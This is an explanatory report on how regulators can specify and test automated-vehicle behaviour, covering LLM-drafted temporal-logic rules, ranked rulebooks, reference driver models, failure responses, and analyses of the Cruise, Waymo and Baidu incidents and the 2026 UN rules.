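Agreement between models doesn't make a formula correct, so Saha and colleagues also used human reviewers. For each final formula, the researchers generated one sequence of events that would break it and asked the reviewers whether that sequence would also break the law. The reviewers said it would in 89 of 106 cases (84%). The researchers left out one formula that no car could break.

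This check can reveal a formula that is too strict, but not one that is too lenient, because the reviewers never saw sequences that the formula allows. The example that Saha and colleagues present as a success has this problem. Virginia drivers must pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit and wait until it has passed. The formula requires only that a car "eventually" pulls over, with no deadline. A car that ignored the emergency vehicle and parked at the roadside ten minutes later would still satisfy the formula. A ten-second limit would fix this, but the law gives no number, so somebody would have to choose one.

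Saha and colleagues identify a shortage of basic statements as the main limitation. They gave the models a list of 352 statements, such as one for whether the car is at a junction. When the list had no suitable statement, the formula left out part of the law. Virginia's section on aggressive driving covers speeding, following too closely and several other acts, but the formula only forbids "aggressive driving". Formulas often omitted exact distances and speeds for the same reason.

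Researchers have also used language models to organise laws and design tests:

- *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) matched 310 Chinese legal provisions to the traffic situations in which they apply, then derived driving requirements from them.
- *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) had models turn traffic laws into scenarios in which a car might break them. People who rated the translations of ten rules generally found them accurate.
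- *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) starts from temporal logic that language models have drafted and generates dangerous test scenarios from it.

A badly translated scenario does less harm than a badly translated rule. It usually wastes one test, whereas the rule could lead a regulator to approve thousands of vehicles that break the law.

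*SanDRA* reverses the roles by having a language model propose what the car should do and a separate program check the proposal against formal traffic rules. It keeps the rules out of the model's prompt because the model might interpret them ambiguously. This seems the better arrangement for a safety standard. Language models can also help draft formulas, but a person who knows the law should check what each one permits and forbids before approving it.

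### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule at once. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used for such cases at the self-driving car developer nuTonomy. They treat each rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. For a speed limit, the number could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the size of the excess.

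A rulebook is a set of such rules ranked by priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less.

Consider a car that comes up behind a broken-down lorry in its lane, where a solid line marks the edge of the lane. The example, adapted from Censi and colleagues, has three possible courses of action:

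| Course | Stays blocked | Crosses the line | Comes too close to the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the lorry | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Cross the line and pass with room to spare | No | Yes | No |

Suppose the rule against staying blocked has the highest priority, and the rules on keeping clearance and not crossing the solid line are not ranked against each other. Stopping is then the worst option, and the car may pass either by crossing the line or by squeezing past. If the regulator ranks clearance above the solid line, the car must cross the line, and if the ranking is reversed, it must squeeze past.

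The same method works in an emergency. If avoiding collisions ranks above not crossing the line, a car going too fast to stop swerves across the line as long as the other lane is clear. This is close to the transparent hierarchy that Li and colleagues' panel wanted for crossing a double yellow line.

Rulebooks suit regulators because a rulebook can be incomplete. Censi and colleagues suggest that a country could settle the most important priorities after a public debate and leave manufacturers to decide the rest. They prove that a manufacturer can add a rule at the bottom, or rank two rules that the regulator left unordered, without reversing any preference the regulator has fixed. An inspector could also read a company's priorities directly from its rulebook and see, for example, whether vehicle A's maker had ranked making progress above staying behind a loading school bus.

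A strict ranking can also produce bad decisions. No amount of compliance with a lower rule can make up for even a tiny violation of a higher one, so a car would break any number of traffic laws to make a very slight impact slightly weaker. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be combined in a weighted sum, which avoids this problem but reintroduces the weights that Koopman wanted to eliminate.

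The order itself can be objectionable. In another of their examples, a car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They show that if a designer ranks collisions for which the car is at fault as worse than those that others cause, the car will stay in its lane. But if the object is a person who has fallen into the road, the car will hit that person even when the alternative is a light scrape with a lorry. A rule that minimised the energy transferred to human bodies would lead to the opposite choice, and the mathematics works equally well for either rule.

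*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses ranked rules written in temporal logic to choose a car's path. The planner minimises violations of the most important rules before considering the others.

### Comparing the machine with a model driver

A regulator can use a reference driver model, a mathematical model of a good human driver, instead of listing required behaviours. If the model driver would have avoided a crash in the same situation, the machine should have avoided it too.

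UN Regulation No. 157 uses driver models to define a "competent and careful human driver". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that these models set benchmarks for three types of scenario, in which another vehicle cuts in, pulls out of the lane or brakes ahead. In the original model, the driver does nothing until the danger is recognisable, waits for a fixed delay, and then brakes hard.

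Waymo's model represents a driver who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict, and Waymo abbreviates this to NIEON. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, finds its braking similar to the regulation's original model. The main difference is the timing of the response, which Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe in detail. Waymo fits a straight line to data from attentive human drivers:

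response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. With an invented intercept of 0.4 seconds and slope of 0.6, the model driver responds in about 0.5 seconds to a child who appears within 0.2 seconds. If a car takes two seconds to drift across, the driver responds in 1.6 seconds, because it takes longer to realise what is happening.

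| | Regulation No. 157's original model | Waymo's model |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | Another vehicle cuts in, pulls out or brakes ahead | Conflicts that any other road user starts |
| Delay before responding | Fixed | Longer when the event unfolds slowly |
| Response | Braking | Braking or swerving, whichever turns out best |
| Test for the machine | Avoid the crashes that the model driver would avoid | Match or beat the model in each group of scenarios |

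Waymo compares its car with a model driver on the number of collisions and the number of likely serious injuries. It groups the scenarios by type of conflict, so good results with cars cutting in cannot offset bad results with cyclists. For pedestrians and cyclists, it also gives the model driver a shorter response time, which makes the test harder to pass. The car may do worse than the model in a single scenario. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical for the car to do better in every scenario, partly because the model always gets the better result of two possible swerves without having to choose between them.

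The model driver is better than most people. In reconstructions of fatal crashes that someone else had started, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk to the responding driver. Kusano and colleagues note that nobody drives this well, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. The weakness is that Waymo chooses the intercept, which determines how difficult its own test is. A regulator using the model would want to set the intercept itself.

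The regulation's models have a different weakness, which is that nobody had validated them against human behaviour in real emergencies. When researchers later ran two of them through 38 near-crashes in which a vehicle had cut in, one generally braked later than the real drivers had, so a machine could match that model and still brake later than ordinary people. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* also questions the regulation's simplified scenarios, and tests them by comparing how the model drivers perform in recorded traffic and in simplified versions of the same events.

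### The collision in Santa Monica

Waymo used its model to defend the car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings. At about 8:30 am, five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front, and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The empty Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but its front right corner hit her.

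Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If these figures are right, the car responded to the emergency much better than a person would have, which probably spared her a worse injury.

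But the comparison starts when the hazard becomes visible, with the model driver also travelling at 17 mph, so it does not address the objection that a careful driver would already have slowed down. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the federal defect investigation, investigators will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" at drop-off time, with children and double-parked cars nearby.

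If the Waymo had been doing 15 mph instead of 17 mph and had started to brake just as hard at the same distance from her, it would have stopped before reaching her. When a car brakes equally hard over the same distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduced the square by 289 − 36 = 253, so the same braking would have stopped the car from any speed up to √253, or about 15.9 mph. An attentive person responding as Waymo's model predicts would also have stopped from about 10 mph. A person who reacted more slowly than the Waymo, but had noticed the double-parked cars and slowed down, could therefore have done better than the Waymo did.

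Waymo still has a reasonable defence of its speed. The car was going 17 mph before it braked, and the limit at the crash site was 25 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, because a 15 mph school limit had ended only about 40 feet before the site. That is possible, but the preliminary findings do not give the car's speed at that point, and a car leaving the school zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph with gentle acceleration. The need to slow down is also easier to see in hindsight, because drivers constantly pass parked cars and a child almost never runs out.

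RSS would not have required a lower speed either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a child hidden behind a parked car, and let the software assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run into the road. They allow this because a car that prepared for every possible hidden danger could hardly move.

Kusano and colleagues state that their method covers only responses to surprising actions by others. Waymo therefore used the model's result to answer a broader question than the model can address, though the model itself was not faulty. This gap is common in the field. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, observe that simulated tests mostly concern avoiding collisions and lack a comprehensive way to assess good driving.

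### Writing down a duty to slow down

A regulator could write the missing requirement in the style of RSS. Suppose that near a school, a car must always be able to stop in the time that a hidden child would need to reach its path. If the gap between the parked vehicles and the car's path is w and the child moves at speed u, the child needs w/u seconds. The car needs its response time ρ plus v/b seconds to brake from speed v at rate b. The highest permitted speed is therefore

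v = b × (w/u − ρ)

With a gap of 1.5 m, a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², the car may do 14 mph if a child walks out at 1.5 m/s, but only 7 mph if the child jogs out at 2.5 m/s. At 4 m/s, the top jogging speed in IEEE's literature review, the limit falls to 3 mph, which is walking pace. A regulator would probably accept 14 mph outside a school and reject 3 mph, but it cannot choose a limit between them from physics alone.

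The regulator also has to say where the duty applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the assumptions about hidden road users vary with location, so stricter assumptions near schools would fit their method. A fixed zone is easy to check, but the Santa Monica collision happened 40 feet beyond the end of one. The duty could instead apply wherever there are double-parked cars, children and a crossing guard. That would match the danger more closely, but the car would have to recognise the scene correctly before it could comply.

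## What should a machine do when part of it fails?

Failure requirements apply when a component breaks, when the software seriously misjudges a situation, or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to drive in. Koopman and Widen point out that an unforeseen event can push a vehicle out of its domain at short notice, so it needs a safe response there too.

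The usual response is to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal, so another action might be safer.

### Why stopping is not always safe

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some standing in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), some passengers got out among moving vehicles. The police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stationary robotaxis.

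A stationary car can also endanger people far from it, for example by blocking a fire engine. Other machines can be dangerous to stop too, such as a two-legged robot that falls over when its power is cut.

The legal scholar Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard that a stop must meet before it counts. The terminology may be changing too. UNECE's *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026), a proposed edit to the UN regulation on automated driving, uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition" in one of its tables, but the new term does not set a minimum standard.

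### One fault from detection to stop

To write a failure requirement, a regulator first lists the faults and departures from design conditions that the vehicle must handle. For each one, the regulator sets a time limit for detecting it, says how the vehicle may drive while degraded, and specifies where the vehicle must stop.

Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when its long-range forward sensor fails. Its other sensors can detect obstacles only up to 40 m ahead. If the car takes 0.5 seconds to respond to an obstacle and then brakes at 4 m/s², it can stop within 40 m from a speed of 16 m/s (58 km/h), so that becomes its maximum speed while the sensor is out. The car then drives to the hard shoulder.

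| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | 0.5 s | 13 m |
| Slow to 16 m/s, braking gently at 2 m/s² | 4.5 s | 92 m |
| Cross to the shoulder at 16 m/s | 10 s | 160 m |
| Stop, braking at 2 m/s² | 8 s | 64 m |
| Total | 23 s | 329 m |

For the first five seconds, the car is going too fast to stop within the distance it can see, so the limit on detection time matters. If the software took five seconds to notice the failure instead of half a second, the car would travel another 113 m at full speed while able to see very little of the road ahead.

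The car could instead brake at 4 m/s² in its own lane and stop within 91 m of the failure. But if a recovery crew took 20 minutes to arrive and a vehicle came along that lane every three seconds, about 400 drivers would have to notice the stationary car in time to avoid it. Stopping in the lane is reasonable only if the car can't steer or can't sense its surroundings well enough to change lanes.

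The right place to stop depends on where the fault occurs, so a requirement needs an entry for each kind of place. One possible set is:

| Where the car is | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Slow down and reach the shoulder or the next exit. Stop in the lane only if it cannot move over safely |
| Hard shoulder | Stay there with its hazard lights on |
| Junction | Clear the junction, then pull in |
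| Level crossing | Drive off the tracks, even with degraded sensors. If it cannot move, tell the passengers to get out and alert the railway |
| Anywhere, after hitting what may be a person | Stay still until it is certain that nobody is under the car or touching it |

The last row takes priority over the junction row. Cruise's software had no such rule in October 2023.

### The Cruise dragging case

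At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

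Cruise (2024) filed a reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent with California's Public Utilities Commission. Combined with Koopman's timeline, it gives this sequence, in seconds from the robotaxi's impact:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
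| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | The traction control system registers a slipping wheel |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent concluded that the first impact might have been unavoidable. Koopman, citing a different page of Exponent's analysis, writes that braking as soon as she landed in the lane would have prevented it. Stopping from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet requires a deceleration of about 5.2 m/s² if braking starts immediately, or 6.9 m/s² if it starts 0.2 seconds later. A fast computer driver might have managed that on a dry road, but a human driver would barely have started braking before the impact.

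The dragging was a separate error. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision according to how severe it seemed. A frontal impact called for an emergency stop, after which the car stayed put. A side impact, which this one seemed to be, called for an "outermost lane stop", in which the car drives to the edge of the road.

The software classified the impact as a side impact because it had lost track of where the pedestrian was. Just before the collision, the laser sensors it relied on detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so even the wrong rule should have kept it there. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software kept looking for a place to stop.

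Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a requirement that covered only broken parts would not have applied. A failure requirement must therefore also cover situations in which the machine has good reason to doubt its perception of its surroundings, such as when a car has just hit something and then lost track of a nearby pedestrian.

The rule in the last row of the table would have applied. After a collision, Cruise's software treated any object that was not a vehicle like a pedestrian, so it had enough information to trigger the rule without identifying her. The rule also doesn't depend on which side of the car was hit. Koopman similarly concludes that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone underneath it.

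Koopman also recommends a brief wait for remote help. When Cruise's remote staff connected, they could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. If it had waited ten seconds, they would probably have had time to keep it from pulling over. The wait would have added little risk on a 25 mph city street, though it would be more dangerous on a dark motorway.

Waymo told the US senator Edward Markey, in a letter published with one from the self-driving truck company Aurora (2026), that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without human confirmation. This may be safe if the car reliably checks for people first, so a regulator should ask to see that check.

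### How the power cut stopped Waymo's cars

Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so readily. Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic signals went dark.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

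Waymo (2026) gave the Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Signals began to fail around noon, and 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point before 11 pm. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. By then, or later that evening, its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

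Each car's decision to wait was defensible by itself, since a driver who is unsure whether a junction is clear should not enter it. The trouble was that many cars needed the same small group of people at once. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. Suppose each car needs an assistant 1.5% of the time. If the cars need help independently, about 45 assistants will be busy on average, and the number will almost never exceed 70. If a power cut makes 800 of those cars need an assistant 15% of the time, while the rest stay at 1.5%, average demand rises to 153 assistants, more than twice the number on duty.

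The actual figures are not public, but any shared cause has this effect. One delay can also cause another. Smith noticed in pictures of the event that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car whose question an assistant had answered might still have to wait until the car blocking it got an answer. Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make such delays worse than the shortage of staff alone would.

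*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first warned companies to avoid the area. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency line, one lasting 53 minutes. The line for reporting blocked streets was thus overloaded at the same time as the remote assistance that should have cleared them.

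The surge in requests does not explain every incident. Firefighters found a Waymo car in their way at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge that Waymo describes.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars that a district has lost power. Both should help in the next power cut but would do less in an earthquake, which could damage roads and phone networks as well as signals. A more general requirement would limit how long a car may wait in a traffic lane for an answer. After, say, 30 seconds, it would have to cross the junction cautiously or pull in somewhere safe, without help.

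### Remote assistance as part of the safety function

A failure requirement should also cover remote assistance staff if a car waits in a junction until they answer, because a slow answer keeps the road blocked for longer. The staff are then part of the safety function, even though companies usually describe their help as advice, since the automated driving system keeps control of the car.

It is useful to test what a vehicle does when no remote specialist answers. Aurora says its trucks must stay safe if a specialist does not respond for any reason, for example by pulling off the motorway. The robotaxi developer Motional says its cars move to or stay in a safe position and stop if they lose the connection. Waymo says its cars can also drive on and find a place to pull over if communications fail. But in the power cut, many cars apparently still had a connection and were waiting in a queue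 for a response. A requirement should therefore list a slow answer as a separate fault from a lost connection.

Under the standard levels of automation, a level 4 vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle can rely on a person to take over. Smith similarly argues that a robotaxi that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, is arguably only level 3.

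**Response time.** *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US developers, focuses on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote assistant. The companies' average latencies ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds each way. When the assistant is giving advice, latency matters less than the time the assistant takes to understand the scene. At 30 mph, a car travels about 3 m in 250 milliseconds, Waymo's median delay from its centres in the Philippines, but 134 m in ten seconds. A car that needs advice should therefore already be slowing down or stopped somewhere safe.

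Latency matters more when a person drives the car remotely. Tesla allows its staff to do this at up to 10 mph as a last resort. At that speed a car moves 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds, which is enough to hit someone standing close to it.

Companies say their cars will reject dangerous advice from remote assistants. This is plausible when an assistant suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in it. It is less plausible when the car requests a fact that its software could not establish with confidence, as with the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. A second assistant could check the most important answers, but both assistants would be looking at the same video, so their mistakes would often coincide. If each were wrong once in 100 times, both would be wrong more often than the once in 10,000 times expected from independent mistakes. The check would also double the demand for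 staff.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge each company's staff could handle. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a California law gave companies until July 2026 to provide a phone line that connects emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. If companies comply, that would prevent another 53-minute call, but it does not limit how long a car itself may wait for an answer.

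### Testing by causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately triggering a fault to see how the machine responds. Engineers might cut the power to a camera, feed the software a frozen image, delay its messages or corrupt its map. They can do this in simulation, on a test bench with the real computers, or in a car on a closed track. They measure how long the system takes to detect the fault, whether it stays within its limits for degraded operation, and where it stops.

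The main advantage is that engineers don't have to wait for rare faults. The harm that a fault causes per mile is roughly

how often it occurs × the chance of a wrong response × the average harm from a wrong response

Fault injection, which means causing faults deliberately, directly measures how likely a machine is to respond wrongly when a fault occurs. A fault that occurs once in 10 million miles will occur about ten times in 100 million miles of fleet driving, but a test team can cause it 300 times in a week. If all 300 responses were correct, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the chance of a wrong response is below 1%. That figure applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and the team still needs other evidence of how often the fault occurs on the road.

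The number of combinations is the main practical limit on fault testing. With 100 faults and 20 kinds of place, a team needs 2,000 tests to try each fault once in each kind of place, and 99,000 to do the same for every pair of faults.

The Cruise case shows why errors should be tested in pairs. On Exponent's account, either error alone would probably have left the car where it was. If the software had wrongly recorded a side impact but the map had been correct, the car would already have been in an acceptable place to stop. It would have made an emergency stop if the software had recorded a frontal impact, even with the map wrong. A team that injected one error at a time could therefore have missed the danger. The team would also have needed to inject false information, because no component was broken. A simpler test, with a dummy lying low in front of the car, might have revealed the problem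 without the team having to guess its cause.

Tests on single cars can't reveal a fleet-wide failure. A Waymo car at a dark signal on a test track would have requested confirmation, received it within seconds and driven on. To find the problem in advance, Waymo would have had to simulate hundreds of cars sending requests at once, with a realistic number of staff and a busy phone line. The results would also have depended on the simulation's assumptions. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as signals, and engineers could easily have left the network failure out of the simulation.

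San Francisco wants companies to rehearse emergencies with city agencies, first in tabletop exercises and then, if an agency asks, on the road. Koopman told Insurance Journal that after the mishandled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. A rehearsal can test whether the phone line works and whether crews can move a stranded car, but it can't provide complete proof.

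### Why harm rates are weak evidence about failures

Serious failures are usually too rare to show up in a harm rate. In its recall documents, Cruise estimated that its collision software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have a 37% to 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without such a collision. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) listed 950 affected vehicles, which were all of its driverless vehicles.

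A fleet with this defect could also have a better safety record than human drivers. On the baseline Waymo uses, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles. Suppose a fleet had such crashes from all other causes at a fifth of that rate. If the defect added one every 10 million miles, the fleet's total rate would still be about a third below the human rate.

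Crash counts also don't capture the worst thing Cruise's car did, which was to drag a pedestrian it had already hit. The event would have counted as one injury crash even if the car had stayed still. Investigators learned about the defect by studying that single crash in detail.

The power cut caused a kind of harm that crash records do not include. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city considers this an undercount because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. It also accepts that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, which would have disrupted traffic anyway.

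A regulator can count how many emergency vehicles a fleet blocked, and for how long, much more easily than it can work out who died because of the delays. Suppose a blocked road raises a patient's chance of dying by two percentage points. If that happens to 50 patients, one more of them will die on average, but no doctor could say which one, even with a complete list of the delays.

SFMTA wants the planning requirements to grow with the size of the fleet. A regulator could go further and limit an operator's fleet in a city to the number of cars it has cleared from the streets in a rehearsal. An operator with 800 cars and enough staff to rescue 100 would then have to hire more people or improve its software before it added any cars.

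## What do the rules for automated vehicles now require?

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. The rules require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. They set no maximum harm rate and describe most of the required behaviour without numbers. Each manufacturer must work out what the requirements mean for its own vehicle, then convince an authority or assessor that the vehicle meets them.

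### Two regulations with nearly the same content

The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, although China, Japan and the United States also take part. It adopted two regulations because countries control vehicle sales in different ways.

UN Regulation No. 185 suits countries where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. It falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a type-approval authority reviews the manufacturer's evidence under Regulation No. 185, while a designated assessor reviews it under the global technical regulation.

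Neither regulation binds manufacturers yet. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

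The global technical regulation takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should start its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot do so must notify the forum in writing and explain why.

Countries recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 treaty. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, records that in January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's rules on the competence of approval authorities also covered countries that only accept an approval granted elsewhere. The UK answered that they covered only the authority granting it. One expert authority can therefore assess a system for many countries, but a lenient one can let a weak system into all of them.

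### Why there are two general tests

A vehicle has to pass both general tests, a requirement that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) describes as a central principle of the draft. A vehicle can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a car that scrapes parked cars slightly more often than a careful driver would is driving worse than a careful human, but few people would call that risk unreasonable.

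A fleet could avoid collisions better than any human driver, but one faulty update could stop all its cars on the motorway at once. Human drivers have no comparable fault, so comparing the fleet with them is not much help. The authority has to decide whether the risk itself is reasonable.

The UN rules don't specify how large a risk must be to count as unreasonable. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show that the remaining risk is below the "unreasonable" threshold, but that the draft has no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The EU does give manufacturers a figure to aim at, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, though it isn't binding.

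Nolte and colleagues, who reviewed UN, EU, British and German documents, warn that flawed safety terminology can complicate relations between regulators and manufacturers and delay the technology. The term "unreasonable risk" is a good example, because who bears the burden of proof depends on the country. It is also the legal standard for vehicle safety in the US, but Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, notes that the regulator there mostly applies it when investigating defects and breaches of standards. In those investigations the regulator has to find the risk, usually after the vehicles are on the road, whereas the UN rules require the manufacturer to show before sale that there is no unreasonable risk.

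### Duties in ordinary driving, emergencies and failures

The UN rules distinguish between nominal, critical and failure situations. Nominal situations are ordinary driving within the operational design domain. In critical situations there is a threat of collision, and in failure situations part of the system or vehicle has stopped working properly.

The table paraphrases the main duties in the January 2026 draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), later changes to Regulation 185 were largely editorial but also affected fallback and data recording.

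| Situation | Main duties | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Detect and respond to relevant objects and events, obey traffic rules, react properly to emergency vehicles, avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably, cause no collisions | Which objects are relevant, and how much disruption is unreasonable |
| Critical | Make an unavoidable collision less severe, and stay put afterwards | How much less severe, and for whom |
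| Failure | Deal with faults and with the edge of the design domain, reaching a minimal risk condition where necessary | How quickly the vehicle must respond, and where it should stop |

The draft requires a system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. Engineers have to decide whether that includes a plastic bag, a fire hose or a cat. An annex to the draft already described animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and in May 2026 an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the question was postponed until July.

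**Traffic rules.** The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes a duty to comply with traffic rules under the relevant law "within the area of operation". In October 2026 the UK pointed out that the adopted rules do not define that area, according to a list of working papers on GlobalAutoRegs (2026). This matters most near borders. If a car operates in Strasbourg and can cross the bridge into Germany, the manufacturer needs to know whether its evidence must also cover German traffic law.

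The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised the same problem in comments on a draft EU act. It does not think an audit is enough to show that a vehicle obeys another country's rules. It wants road tests in each country that an approval covers, and a physical check that the vehicle detects when it crosses a border and adapts.

**Disruption.** GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify the duty not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. Under the proposal, a vehicle may join a motorway, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though others have to adjust their speed. These easy cases don't help an authority judge a robotaxi that waits two minutes at a dark traffic signal, as Waymo's cars did repeatedly during the San Francisco power cut.

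**Emergency vehicles and police.** Another proposal, on GlobalAutoRegs, states that the automated driving system itself is always responsible for detecting and responding to priority vehicles such as ambulances. It would delete examples in which remote staff step in. If the final guidance includes this, a company could not rely on its phone line to get a car out of an ambulance's way. A separate proposal on GlobalAutoRegs is less strict about instructions from police officers and other road safety agents. A system with a fallback user (a person in the car who can take over) could respond by handing that person control.

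**Unavoidable collisions.** Under the draft, if a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". If an obstacle appears 12 m in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, a car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² hits it at about 24 km/h. A car that brakes equally hard but responds in 0.5 seconds hits it at about 38 km/h, with about two and a half times the energy. Both cars brake to reduce the severity, so this duty alone does not distinguish between them. The authority has to apply the general test of what a competent and careful driver would have achieved.

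The UK's October papers list several open questions about the condition a vehicle must reach when it can't continue, including how to define it, how to assess its risk and what the vehicle must do afterwards. A requirement covering failures needs answers to all of these.

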